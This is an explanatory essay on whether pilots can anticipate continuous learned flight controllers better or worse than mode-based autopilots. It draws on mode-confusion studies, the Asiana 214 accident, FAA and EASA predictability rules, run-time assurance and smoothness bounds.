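# Are Continuous Learned Flight Controllers Harder to Anticipate than Mode-Based Automation?

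## What is being compared, and what counts as anticipating a controller?

Flight automation steers an aircraft or manages its height and speed while the pilots supervise. On airliners, most of it works through named modes. The crew selects a mode such as "climb" or "hold altitude", the automation follows that mode's rules, and a display shows which mode is active. A decades-old complaint about this arrangement is that pilots lose track of the active mode or miss a change, and the aircraft then does something they did not expect.

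Engineers can instead train a neural network on simulated or recorded flights to turn flight data directly into commands, without a list of modes. Such a controller cannot be in the wrong mode, but it also gives the pilot no mode name from which to work out what the aircraft will do next. Whether pilots would predict the aircraft better or worse without modes is an open question. No published study appears to have had pilots fly with two matched controllers, one of each kind, and counted how often each surprised them. The evidence is indirect, and much of the disagreement over it comes from loose use of the words "mode", "continuous" and "anticipate".

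### Modes and learned policies

A mode is a discrete state in which the automation follows one fixed set of rules. Mode-based logic is a set of modes plus the conditions for switching between them. Some mode changes are commanded, meaning the pilot makes them by pressing a button. Others are automatic, meaning the software makes them when it detects a condition, such as the approach of a selected altitude. Many automatic changes begin with a pilot's choice, because the crew can arm a mode, which means selecting it to take over later. An armed mode may take over many minutes after the crew selects it.

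The mode annunciator is the cockpit display that names the active and armed modes, usually in a strip along the top of the main flight display. Mode confusion occurs when the pilot is wrong about which mode is active or what that mode does. Automation surprise is broader and covers any action, or failure to act, that the pilot did not expect from the automation, so a controller without modes can still cause it.

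A learned policy is a function from observed state to action whose parameters come from training. It can be written *a* = π(*s*), where *s* is a list of measured quantities such as altitude and airspeed, and *a* is the command. In mode-based logic, the command also depends on the active mode *q*, so *a* = f(*s*, *q*), and a separate set of rules determines when *q* changes. A pilot with some grasp of π can predict the learned policy from the flight situation alone, but predicting a mode-based controller also requires knowing *q*.

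That proviso is easier to meet if π stays the same. A frozen policy's parameters do not change in service, so identical inputs give identical commands on every flight. An adaptive controller keeps changing its parameters in flight, so what a pilot learned about it last month may no longer hold, and claims about either type of controller do not carry over to the other.

### The level-off at 10,000 feet

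Take an aircraft that is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and must level off at 10,000 feet. A mode-based autopilot does this in three modes. (The numbers here are illustrative; real autopilots differ.)

In climb mode, the autopilot holds 1,500 feet per minute with altitude capture armed. When 300 feet remain, the switching condition is met, the annunciator changes, and capture mode automatically takes over. Capture mode sets the climb rate, in feet per minute, to five times the number of feet remaining, so the rate falls from 1,500 at 300 feet to 750 at 150 feet and 100 at 20 feet. At 20 feet, hold mode automatically takes over and keeps the aircraft at 10,000 feet until the crew selects something else. The point at which capture begins depends on the climb rate. In a climb of 3,000 feet per minute, it would begin with 600 feet remaining.

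The learned version is a single function of altitude error (the feet remaining to 10,000), vertical speed, airspeed and weight. Many times a second, the computer feeds the current values into the network, which outputs a command for the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose. Far below 10,000 feet, these commands sustain the climb, and near 10,000 feet they keep the aircraft level. In between, the climb eases off, perhaps earlier in a heavy aircraft than in a light one, but no engineer specified "300 feet" and no part of the network is named "capture".

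### Three meanings of "continuous"

People who call a learned controller continuous may have any of three properties in mind.

- *Graded commands.* The output can take any value within a range, so that 2.3 degrees of pitch is as available as 2.4, instead of a handful of fixed settings.
- *A mapping without jumps.* A small enough change in the inputs changes the command by as little as one likes. This is the mathematician's sense of the word.
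- *No named internal state.* Nothing in the controller plays the part of *q*.

A controller can have one of these properties without the others. The mode-based level-off has graded commands, and they don't jump when capture begins, because the climb rule and the capture rule both give 1,500 feet per minute with 300 feet remaining. Only the mode label changes at that point. A network that learns to choose among five fixed turn rates has no modes, but its commands come in steps and must jump wherever the choice changes. A learned controller that joins several formulas at thresholds found in training can have graded commands and no named modes, but its commands can still jump at those thresholds.

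A learned controller can also have internal state that isn't named. A recurrent network, for example, carries memory from one moment to the next, so it can issue different commands in two situations that look identical on the instruments. The policy in the level-off example has no such memory, which makes it the simplest case of a learned controller for this comparison.

A function can have no jumps and still be so steep that a ten-foot change in altitude completely changes the command. A limit on local sensitivity, meaning how much the action changes for a small change in the input, would rule this out. The upper bound on this sensitivity over a region is called the function's Lipschitz constant there.

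### What a pilot has to predict

Anticipation means correctly predicting what the automation will do next, early enough to act on the prediction. "Next" can mean different things. Suppose the climbing aircraft is passing 9,000 feet.

The shortest-term prediction is of the controller's next command. A pilot can easily predict that the mode-based autopilot will keep climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. The learned policy will probably do much the same, and a pilot who has watched it for the past minute can guess this without understanding how it works.

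A longer prediction covers the flight path over the next half-minute. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft climbs 25 feet per second, so the mode-based version will reach 9,700 feet in 28 seconds. At 30 seconds it will be near 9,750 feet and just starting to ease its climb. The pilot can work this out from one rule and some arithmetic. With the learned policy, the pilot has to judge how the command will change as all the inputs change together.

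The hardest thing to predict, and often the most important, is when the aircraft's behaviour will change. If "change" means a change of mode, the learned policy never changes, so it would count as easier to anticipate by definition. A fair test has to define the change by what the aircraft does, for instance when its climb rate falls below 1,400 feet per minute. The mode-based aircraft reaches that point with 280 feet left to climb, and the learned one also reaches it at some altitude. In both cases, the test can record whether the pilot foresaw it.

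Anticipating an action is different from being able to explain it afterwards. After an aircraft levels off early, a software tool might establish that weight contributed most to the command. That helps an investigator but may be no use to a pilot at 9,000 feet. Conversely, someone who has watched a hundred level-offs may time the next one well without knowing why the controller behaves as it does. Machine-learning researchers use "simulatability" to mean how easily a person can work out a model's output for a given input. This is close to predicting the next command, but it does not cover predicting the path over the next half-minute, because the pilot must also work out what the inputs will be.

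### The regulatory yardstick

Aviation law already has a requirement of this kind. Section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1302) covers the equipment that the crew of a large transport airplane operates from their seats. According to *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, in the online Code (eCFR), the "operationally-relevant behavior" of this equipment must be "predictable and unambiguous", and its design must enable the crew to intervene in a way that suits the task. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a counterpart, CS 25.1302, printed with its *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. It states both requirements in the same words, except for British spelling.

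The American rule assesses equipment for use by qualified crew members trained on it, so a controller need not be obvious to someone without that training. The rule concerns behaviour that matters to the crew's work, not the mechanism behind it, so neither unreadable network weights nor neatly documented mode logic would decide compliance on its own. It sets no time horizon and no share of predictions that a crew must get right. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the advisory circular issued with the rule, recommends ways to design and evaluate system behaviour to reduce design-related crew errors. Jetwhine (2019), an aviation blog, explains "operational relevance" as the combined effect of the system's logic, its controls and displays, and the crew's own awareness of what it is doing. On that reading, predictability depends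 on both the crew and the equipment. A separate rule, 14 CFR 25.1329(i), specifically covers autopilots and related guidance equipment. As quoted by the US Department of Transportation (2013), it requires the design to minimise crew errors and confusion about how the system behaves.

EASA's rules for AI are still in draft. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that should keep safety at its current level. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by 10 September 2026 the comment period had closed and the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

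That same month, EASA (2026) summarised the framework for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific under the themes of AI assurance, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics. Predictability is not a named theme. The closest requirements are that users have the information they need to understand the system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and that evidence shows the system performs safely within a declared operational domain. EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage unexpected behaviour after deployment. A NASA presentation does list a "lack of predictability and explainability" among the challenges that EASA saw in machine learning.

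Part of the difficulty is that nobody writes down a learned policy's behaviour in advance. EASA concedes that this behaviour may be hard to describe fully through requirements, as developers do for conventional software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a trained network breaks the chain conventional certification uses to trace code back to written requirements, because the network's behaviour comes from training and the weights, which no requirements document specifies. The paper also treats this as a failure of determinism, which overstates the case for a frozen policy, since the same input still gives the same output. However, an instructor has no document in which to look up that output.

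*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the concept paper EASA issued in June 2026, describes the agency's substitute for tracing each output to a rule. The developer declares the conditions the system can handle and shows that it operates within them. The concept paper also calls for "operational explainability", which means giving the user the right information at the right level of detail and the right moment. A pilot who knows that the flight is inside the declared conditions has grounds for trusting the level-off, but cannot tell from this alone at what altitude the climb will start to ease, unless an explanation gives it beforehand.

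It is also unclear how far the new rules would apply to a controller like the one in the example. It fits EASA's Level 2, which covers systems that take automatic actions under human oversight. But 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a site about drone regulation, reports that the 2025 proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. The first exclusion would cover many flight controllers, and the second would cover adaptive ones. The June concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened to comment until August, extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and reward. For now, the explicit requirement for predictable behaviour is in section 25.1302 and its European equivalent.

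### The two arguments

The argument for the learned policy is that it removes *q*, a variable that the pilot of a mode-based aircraft has to track and that can change without anyone touching a button. A pilot who has *q* wrong may expect a level-off while the aircraft climbs straight through 10,000 feet. Without *q*, that error cannot occur, and the commands depend only on altitude, speed and weight, which the crew can already find out. If the function changes gradually, a situation close to a familiar one produces a similar command, and a pilot who misjudges the situation slightly will be only slightly wrong about the command. Pilots already learn this kind of relationship when they learn through practice, without labels, how an aircraft responds to the stick at different speeds.

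The argument that modes are easier to anticipate starts with their labels. The word "capture" stands for a rule that pilots learned in training, and the armed indication warns them of the change. Two pilots can also use the word to check each other's expectations. With a learned policy, pilots have to work out the rule from experience, over several quantities that vary together, and the display doesn't show when the climb is about to ease. Gradual changes help pilots predict the next second, but help much less with the next half-minute. Pilots also run out of experience to draw on at the edge of the policy's training distribution, where examples become sparse or stop, and the cockpit may not show that the aircraft is there. They will probably invent informal categories, such as "it levels off early when we're heavy", but no designer has checked that these are true.

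## Would removing modes end mode confusion?

Good evidence shows that pilots often misidentify the active mode, *q*. It is harder to say whether a controller without *q* would prevent comparable errors, because that depends on what else pilots can't see.

### How modes defeat a prediction

Modes make an autopilot hard to predict because the same input has different effects in different modes, the mode can change without a command, and the conditions for a change may be too many to remember. The level-off at 10,000 feet shows how these difficulties combine.

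Suppose capture mode took over at 9,700 feet. The aircraft is now passing 9,850 feet, and its climb rate has fallen to 750 feet per minute. An air traffic controller assigns a lower altitude, and the pilot dials it into the altitude selector. Degani, Heymann and colleagues worked out what happens next in one modern airliner by flying its autopilot at length in a simulator and charting its mode changes (*Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, 2000).

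If the pilot selects 9,800 feet, that autopilot stays in capture mode and the aircraft levels off at the new altitude. If the pilot selects 9,600 feet, the autopilot switches to vertical speed mode with no altitude target, and the aircraft keeps climbing at 750 feet per minute, reaching 11,350 feet two minutes later. Both selected altitudes are below the aircraft, and the annunciator shows capture mode in both cases when the pilot turns the knob. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below 9,700 feet, where capture began, and no cockpit display shows that number.

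The training manual implies that any selection below the aircraft's current altitude cancels the capture. This is true for 9,600 feet but not for 9,800. After the change, the annunciator shows "vertical speed" whether or not the aircraft is going to level off. Pilots call the bad outcome "kill the capture".

Nor can a pilot easily reconstruct the missing number. This autopilot begins capture when

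*remaining altitude* = (*climb rate*)² / (2 *N*g)

where *N* is the acceleration of the level-off manoeuvre as a fraction of gravity, g. If *N* is 0.05 (an illustrative value), a climb at 1,500 feet per minute enters capture about 190 feet early, and a climb at 3,000 feet per minute about 780 feet early. By the time the air traffic controller calls, the aircraft has already slowed its climb, so the rate that fixed the number is no longer on the instruments.

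Degani and colleagues found matching incident reports. In one, a crew climbing to 27,000 feet had just left 26,500 when air traffic control cleared them down to 24,000. The autopilot was already in capture mode. The first officer selected 24,000, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, too slowly for either pilot to notice. They found out at 28,500 feet, when the air traffic controller asked for their altitude.

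The researchers also did a formal analysis. They ran a model of the autopilot in step with a model of what a pilot knows from the manual and the display, and looked for points where the same action could lead to either of two outcomes and the pilot could not predict which. One such case was turning the altitude selector during capture. The autopilot is completely deterministic, so its behavior is ambiguous only to someone relying solely on the manual and the display.

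### How often pilots get it wrong

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied (15 percent), about two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that there were modes and features of the flight management system they did not understand. This system flies a programmed route and manages altitude and speed along it. Pilots who had problems to report may have been more likely to reply. But in an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots, roughly 55 percent of those with over a year on the aircraft also said that the automation still surprised them.

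Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots, 14 of them experienced on the 737-300 and six finishing their training for it, on an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Most handled routine tasks well, and the problems arose in unusual situations. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 described pulling the throttles back, reversing thrust and braking, but left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically. That procedure works above 64 knots, when the autothrottle is in a hold mode and leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still advancing the levers to take-off power and will push them forward again when the pilot lets go.

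The pilots were answering a question rather than handling a staged emergency, so their answers show what they knew but not what they would have done with the levers moving under their hands. Some said afterwards that they would have held the levers back. Another question tested anticipation more directly. When asked which autothrottle modes the display would show during the take-off roll, only five of the 20 pilots named both, although they would have seen the same sequence on every take-off in service with the autothrottle on.

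Pilots pay less attention to the mode display than its designers intended. Boeing's annunciator briefly draws a green box around each new mode, yet Boeing research quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) indicates that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of these highlighted changes.

An eye-tracking study described by Mumaw (2000) in *What's it doing now?* gives some idea why. Twenty airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour while a team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, including Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens, recorded where they looked. At several points, the team showed a false mode on the annunciator to see who would notice. The pilots watched basic flight data such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display. They frequently failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and they missed automatic changes. Sometimes they read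 the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Eye-tracking can't establish what a pilot understood, and Mumaw and Billman caution in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can look at an indication without taking it in and can know about one they have not looked at. But the researchers also tested the pilots' knowledge and recorded what they did, and those measures supported the same conclusions.

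This finding is somewhat encouraging for a learned policy. Pilots neglect the display that a modeless controller would remove, and they already watch some of the quantities its commands would depend on. But watching those quantities may not be enough to predict the commands.

### More rules than anyone remembers

Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues*, traced how the modes accumulated. Each mode has its own controller, and only one controller is active at a time in each part of the flight task. When designers want a function that they can't get by extending or combining the existing ones, they add a mode, and most of the old modes stay. The Boeing 727 of 1964 had four functions for controlling height. The Boeing 757 of 1983 had sixteen for height and speed, plus automatic protection against stalling and overspeeding. (The 727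 had no autothrottle, so part of the growth is in work that its pilots did by hand.)

The rules for moving between modes grew in number too. Researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado counted 289 rules for changes between the vertical modes of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, and the pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them, according to Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005). In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) found 44 rules for just four modes on the 737 and estimated that the whole aircraft might have 100 to 200. The operations manual was sometimes incomplete or wrong, so he also had to consult a maintenance manual, instructors and a simulator.

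Vakil and Hansman asked pilots which mode changes were hard, and found that those changes had many independent paths through their logic. Javaux tried to predict which parts of a rule a pilot would forget. He proposed that memory simplifies the rules in two ways.

Through *frequential simplification*, pilots forget conditions that rarely matter. On the 737, pressing the altitude hold switch holds the present altitude unless the aircraft has locked on to the glide slope, the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. Pilots press the switch several times a flight but almost never while on the glide slope, so they remember the rule as "press the switch". When an air traffic controller asks them to level off late in an approach, they press it repeatedly and nothing happens.

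In *inferential simplification*, pilots apply a common pattern to cases that don't fit it. In most climbs, altitude capture takes over as the aircraft nears the selected altitude, and pilots come to expect this of every climb. But when a 737 climbs in go-around mode after an abandoned landing, with two autopilots engaged, altitude capture takes over only if two extra conditions are met. The selected altitude must be more than 1,000 feet above the altitude at which the go-around began, and the trim of the tail surface must suit a single autopilot. If either condition fails, the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude. Both are usually met, and go-arounds are rare, so pilots seldom learn from experience that their expectation is wrong.

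Javaux called his results preliminary. He relied on instructors' estimates of how often each condition arises, though the instructors also confirmed some errors that he had predicted before anyone reported them. Neither kind of forgetting he describes is specific to modes. A pilot could also forget an input that rarely affects what a learned policy does.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flying as Asiana 214 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, the aircraft was well above the proper approach path five nautical miles out. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that climbs or descends to the selected altitude. AIN's *Asiana 214* recounts that the crew had earlier set that altitude to 3,000 feet. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the mode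 started a climb.

The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into its hold mode, where it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots noticed. The pilot flying then pitched the nose down to regain the path, and later in the approach the aircraft slowed dangerously with nothing adding thrust. AIN notes that switching off both flight directors (the displays that guide the pilot's steering) at the same moment would have reset the autothrottle, and that Asiana's procedures called for this.

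One button had the opposite of the effect the pilot wanted, and moving the levers unintentionally switched off speed control. The NTSB still put the crew first in its finding of probable cause, citing their handling of the descent, the unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to go around. It said the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, contributed by making mode error more likely.

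A speed controller with no hold mode would have added thrust as the aircraft slowed, provided it was still engaged. But Boeing's hold mode determined what automatic thrust should do when the pilot pulls the levers to idle, and designers of a learned controller would have to decide that too. If the controller gives way, the crew has to know.

### The case for removal

Mode error requires some state *q* that the pilot doesn't know and that changes what happens next. If two values of *q* fit everything the pilot has noticed but lead to different commands, the pilot can reason correctly and still predict the wrong command. A learned policy without memory computes its command as *a* = π(*s*), where *s* includes the pilot's own selections, such as the target altitude. Each *s* produces only one command, so the kind of ambiguity that Degani and colleagues found can't arise if the pilot knows *s*.

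Removing modes helps in the level-off. Suppose a pilot at 9,850 feet changes the target altitude from 10,000 feet to 9,600. The policy's altitude input changes from 150 feet below target to 250 feet above it, and a policy trained to reach its target lowers the nose. There is no capture mode, so the policy has no record of where a capture began. Nothing that happened a minute ago can change the result, and nobody has to remember 289 rules.

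Vakil and Hansman offer some support for this idea. They remark that pilots seem to understand the continuous behaviour of automation well, while researchers worry about its mode changes. But they made the remark in passing and did not test it, and the controllers they had in mind each held a simple target, such as a fixed climb rate. A network that combines many inputs is much harder to understand.

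For *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe used a questionnaire to ask 202 airline pilots to explain incidents in which properly working automation had surprised a crew, and analysed 178 of the replies. In the incident that was easiest to explain, an aircraft turned too late to join the radio beam leading to the runway and flew through it. Of the pilots who saw this case, 83 percent gave only acceptable explanations. The researchers attribute this to its similarity to manual flight, since a pilot flying by hand at the same speed and angle would overshoot too. Of the pilots who saw the altitude-capture trap, which has no equivalent in manual flight, 49 percent gave only acceptable explanations. If a learned policy flew much as a good pilot does, crews could draw on their own flying experience to understand it.

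In the same study, however, pilots did worst, at 21 percent, on a descent that missed its altitude restrictions. The flight computer calculates the descent path from the aircraft's position, height, ground speed and energy, and pilots can't see the calculation. Hidden calculations, as well as modes, can therefore make a controller opaque.

Flying experience did not predict how well pilots explained the incidents, but those who rated the flight management system as more predictable gave better explanations overall. Understanding the system may make it seem predictable, but the study can't show which came first. Explaining a past event is also easier than foreseeing one.

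### Earlier attempts to do without modes

Engineers were trying to cut the number of modes long before learned controllers were an option. In the early 1980s, Antonius Lambregts, then at Boeing, designed a system known as total energy control. Conventional autopilots use the elevator for one target and the throttle for another, and swap these roles from mode to mode. Lambregts started from a relation that holds in any ordinary climb or descent:

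(*T* − *D*) / *W* = γ + *V̇* / g

Here *T* is thrust, *D* drag, *W* weight, γ the angle of the flight path in radians and *V̇* the rate at which the aircraft gains speed. The left side is the energy available, and the right side shows how the aircraft divides it between climbing and accelerating. Total energy control therefore uses the throttle to set the total and the elevator to set the split, and the same core handles climbs, descents and speed changes.

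The controller can no longer meet both its climb and airspeed targets once the throttle reaches its limit. At full power, each extra degree of climb reduces airspeed by about a third of a knot per second. The designer has to decide which target the controller will miss, normally the climb. The aircraft then follows a different priority, and the pilot has to know it. This can happen without a named mode, and a learned controller would have the same limit because the engines set it. Training might make the trade-off gradual but would not remove it.

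NASA researchers took another approach in the early 2000s with the H-mode, named after the relation between a horse and its rider. The pilot and the automation share one control stick, and each can sense the forces the other applies. Instead of choosing from a long menu of modes, the pilot can take a "tight rein" for close control or a "loose rein" to leave more to the automation. The pilot feels the automation's intended actions through the stick, which makes the design an attractive way to address pilots' failure to check the annunciator.

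Shared control can also confuse pilots, because the pilot and the automation may be working toward different targets. Suppose the pilot commands two degrees nose-down, the automation commands two degrees nose-up, and the system averages them. The aircraft follows neither command. The pilot feels resistance and can't easily tell whether the automation has detected a danger or is still following an old target. The low-speed aborted take-off is a crude version of this conflict, with the pilot pulling the levers back while the autothrottle pushes them forward. A mode caused that conflict, but a learned policy that kept correcting for the pilot's input as if it were a gust would produce the same struggle without one. If the system gives the pilot's input more weight in some situations than in others, the pilot has to keep track of that weight too.

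### An input nobody watches

The argument for removing modes assumed that the pilot knows *s*. We can split *s* into *v*, the inputs the pilot is following, and *h*, the inputs the pilot is not following. The command is then π(*v*, *h*), and *h* plays the same role that *q* did. Two situations that look the same to the pilot can therefore lead to different commands.

The learned level-off had aircraft weight as an input. A crew that usually flies at similar weights may learn that the climb eases at a certain altitude and forget that weight matters, just as Javaux's pilots forgot about the glide slope. When the aircraft is unusually heavy, it eases off early, and the crew doesn't understand why because nobody thought to connect the level-off with the weight, even though the weight was available in the cockpit.

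Even in the mode-based autopilot, the altitude-capture trap depended on an altitude the pilot couldn't see, 9,700 feet in the example. The pilot could have read the mode correctly on the annunciator and still not known what turning the selector would do. Removing the word "capture" from the display would not have removed the trap if the logic still used that altitude.

On-off inputs can cause more confusion than continuous ones. If a policy responds gradually to weight, a slight misjudgement matters little, and is much less serious than discovering that the aircraft will never level off. But a policy that takes "ice protection on" as an input can learn to fly one way with it off and quite another with it on, which effectively gives it two modes that the annunciator doesn't list.

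Recurrent networks are even harder to anticipate because their commands also depend on a hidden input, the network's own memory, which no instrument shows. Designers have good reason to want memory. A policy that can't measure the wind directly can infer more about it from how the aircraft has responded over the last few seconds than from the current readings alone. An unrestricted recurrent network has no cut-off for how far back its memory can reach, but a designer can compromise by feeding the network a short, fixed window of recent data instead. Anything older then can't affect the command, and a pilot who has been watching has at least seen the relevant history.

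### Switching comes back

An aircraft with a learned controller still needs a way to turn it on and off, so the pilot can still be wrong about a two-valued *q*. Engineers are likely to add more modes.

One likely addition is run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a complex controller and hands the aircraft to a simpler backup when it calculates that a limit is at risk. This suits neural networks because engineers can analyse the monitor and the backup by conventional means even if they can't analyse the network that way. Suppose the learned level-off must never take the aircraft above 10,200 feet. Many times a second, the monitor calculates how high the aircraft would go if the backup began levelling off now, and it switches to the backup when the result reaches 10,200 feet.

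If the backup levels off at the same 0.05 g as before, the monitor switches when

*altitude* + (*climb rate*)² / (2 × 0.05 g) = 10,200 feet

This is the old capture condition with a different target. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute would trip the monitor at about 10,000 feet, while one climbing at 3,000 feet per minute would trip it at about 9,420 feet. The pilot would again see the aircraft change behaviour at an altitude that depends on the climb rate and might not appear on any display.

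The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it handed back control as soon as the projection fell below 10,200, the two controllers might alternate several times a second, so designers usually add a margin or a delay. As a result, which controller is flying depends on what happened earlier, and two aircraft at the same height and speed may be flown by different controllers.

These switches would be rare if the policy worked well. That is good for safety, but it makes the switches harder to anticipate because crews would have almost no experience of them. Today's protective mode changes already have this problem. On the 737, if a commanded climb is too steep to sustain, the autopilot switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode to stop the airspeed from falling. Javaux found that some pilots did not know this rule existed.

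A designer could smooth the handover by letting the backup gradually correct the policy's commands as the aircraft nears the limit. The aircraft's behaviour would no longer change abruptly, but the commands near the limit would differ from those the crew had learned to expect from the policy alone.

### Which surprises would go

Sarter and Woods sorted their pilots' descriptions of surprises and poorly understood features into categories, which allow a rough estimate of what a learned policy without memory would change. The counts are from their study, and the last column is an inference from the arguments above.

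| What pilots described | Reports | With a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| The computer rejected data the pilot typed in | 54 | Remains |
| The mode changed without a command | 28 | Disappears, except where a monitor or protection function switches |
| The pilot could not foresee or understand how the aircraft would follow its calculated vertical path | 25 | Remains, and could get worse |
| The pilot did not understand rarely used modes and features | 14 | The modes disappear; rarely important inputs take their place |
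| The pilot lost track of which target was active | 10 | Changes form: fewer competing targets, but more inputs to follow |
| The approach mode would not disengage | 6 | Changes form: the pilot must know how to disengage the policy |

Removing modes would most directly address two kinds of report in this sample, uncommanded changes and rarely used modes, which add up to 42. Typing errors and calculated paths add up to 79. These counts don't measure danger, and many of the data-entry problems arose because the airline was running three versions of the software at once. Even so, a good part of what pilots called surprising had little to do with being in the wrong mode. The 25 reports about the vertical path are the most awkward for the learned policy, because pilots can't picture how the path is calculated and would have much the same difficulty with a neural network.

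Removing modes would probably reduce confusion most in altitude control. Vakil and Hansman reviewed 184 reports of automation problems that pilots filed between 1990 and 1994 and found that 62.7 percent involved height or speed. They warn that the share may be inflated, since air traffic control radar measures altitude more precisely than position and pilots may therefore report altitude errors more often. But the altitude-capture trap and the 289 rules are also found in the vertical modes.

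### Fewer modes, better displayed

A designer who accepts this might still prefer to repair the modes rather than remove them. Designers have already consolidated some modes. The 757 dropped the older 747's turbulence mode, and Vakil and Hansman think this was probably because a better altitude hold could do the same job. A more capable level change mode also replaced one that held airspeed. The total number of modes still grew because designers added new functions faster than they removed old ones.

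Better displays look more promising. Degani and colleagues outline a method for finding the simplest display that shows the pilot what each available action will do. The method starts with a coarse description of the system and splits a state only where a single action could have two importantly different results. A mark at 9,700 feet on the altitude scale, along with a corrected manual, would be enough for the altitude-capture trap. So would a message showing whether the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude.

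Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, similarly proposes adding a screen that shows in simple graphics what the autopilot is doing now and what it will do next. He notes that earlier redesigns had already reduced confusion and errors, but that the newest airliners hardly use those redesigns. He attributes this to economics, since manufacturers want pilots to be able to move between versions of an aircraft on the same licence rating, and want to avoid certification risk and training costs.

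This kind of display could also work for a learned policy. If the policy is frozen, a computer can run it forward from the present situation and draw the expected path, though wind and later instructions make that path uncertain, as they do any forecast. Much of the benefit that proponents of removing modes attribute to their absence would then come from the display. If the cost of retraining and certification has kept a better mode display off new airliners, it will be an even bigger obstacle to replacing the controller itself.

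## How smoothly does a learned policy respond to small changes?

The case for a learned policy depends on its commands changing gradually. With many trained policies, they don't unless engineers enforce it. Some tasks also require an abrupt choice, and two nearly identical flights can diverge even when the commands change gradually.

### What a smoothness bound tells an observer

A policy has Lipschitz constant *K* over a region if *K* is the smallest number for which any two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ in that region satisfy

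|π(*s*₁) − π(*s*₂)| ≤ *K* × *d*(*s*₁, *s*₂)

where *d* is the distance between the states. An observer who knows *K* and the command in one state can put limits on the command in any nearby state, without knowing anything else about the network.

For the level-off at 10,000 feet, we can express the command as a climb rate to make it easy to compare with the mode-based version. Suppose the learned policy's command changes by at most 6 feet per minute for each foot of altitude, and a pilot has seen it command 1,000 feet per minute at 9,800 feet. At the same speed and weight, the command must be between 940 and 1,060 feet per minute at 9,810 feet, between 700 and 1,300 at 9,850 feet, and between 400 and 1,600 at 9,900 feet. The last range is too wide to help the pilot much in predicting the command.

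Each additional input widens the range of possible commands. If the command can also change by up to 20 feet per minute for each tonne of weight, an aircraft five tonnes heavier than the familiar one extends the range by 100 feet per minute in each direction. At 9,810 feet, the range becomes 840–1,160 feet per minute.

*K* also depends on where the aircraft is, because the command should barely respond to altitude far below 10,000 feet but must respond to it near 10,000 feet. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) distinguish a global constant, which must cover even the place where the policy responds most sharply, from local constants, which each hold in one neighbourhood. They note that forcing one global limit on a policy can rule out the best solution. A pilot who relied on a global constant would overestimate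 how sharply the command could change during most of the climb.

Mode-based logic can satisfy the same inequality. In the example, the climb rate does not depend on altitude in climb mode, and it changes by 5 feet per minute for each foot of altitude in capture mode. The whole manoeuvre therefore has *K* = 5 as long as capture stays armed. The inequality fails only where a change of mode makes the command jump.

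### A slope compared with a threshold

To see which kind of error is worse, suppose designers want heavy aircraft to climb more slowly over the last thousand feet. The mode-based version climbs at 1,500 feet per minute if the aircraft weighs less than 60 tonnes and at 1,000 otherwise. The learned version commands 1,250 feet per minute at 60 tonnes and 25 less for each extra tonne. A pilot knows both rules perfectly but believes the aircraft is two tonnes lighter than it is.

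With the learned version, the pilot's prediction is wrong by 50 feet per minute on every flight. With the mode-based version, the prediction is wrong by 500 feet per minute when the true weight is between 60 and 62 tonnes and exactly right otherwise, so its average error depends on how often the aircraft flies at those weights.

| Weights flown, evenly spread | Flights mispredicted with the threshold | Average error with the threshold (ft/min) | Average error with the slope (ft/min) |
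|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55 tonnes | none | 0 | 50 |
| 50–70 tonnes | 1 in 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 58–62 tonnes | 1 in 2 | 250 | 50 |

In general, if the jump has size *J* and a share *P* of flights falls in the misjudged gap, the threshold's average error is *J* × *P*. The slope's error is *K* times the pilot's misjudgement. In this example, the threshold has the smaller average error when fewer than one flight in ten falls in the gap.

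In the middle row, the two rules change by the same total amount over the same range of weights, and their average errors are equal. The smooth rule replaces a rare error of 500 feet per minute with a constant error of 50. This is better if nobody would notice an error of 50, but worse if the pilot needs an exact answer most of the time and can double-check the cases near 60 tonnes.

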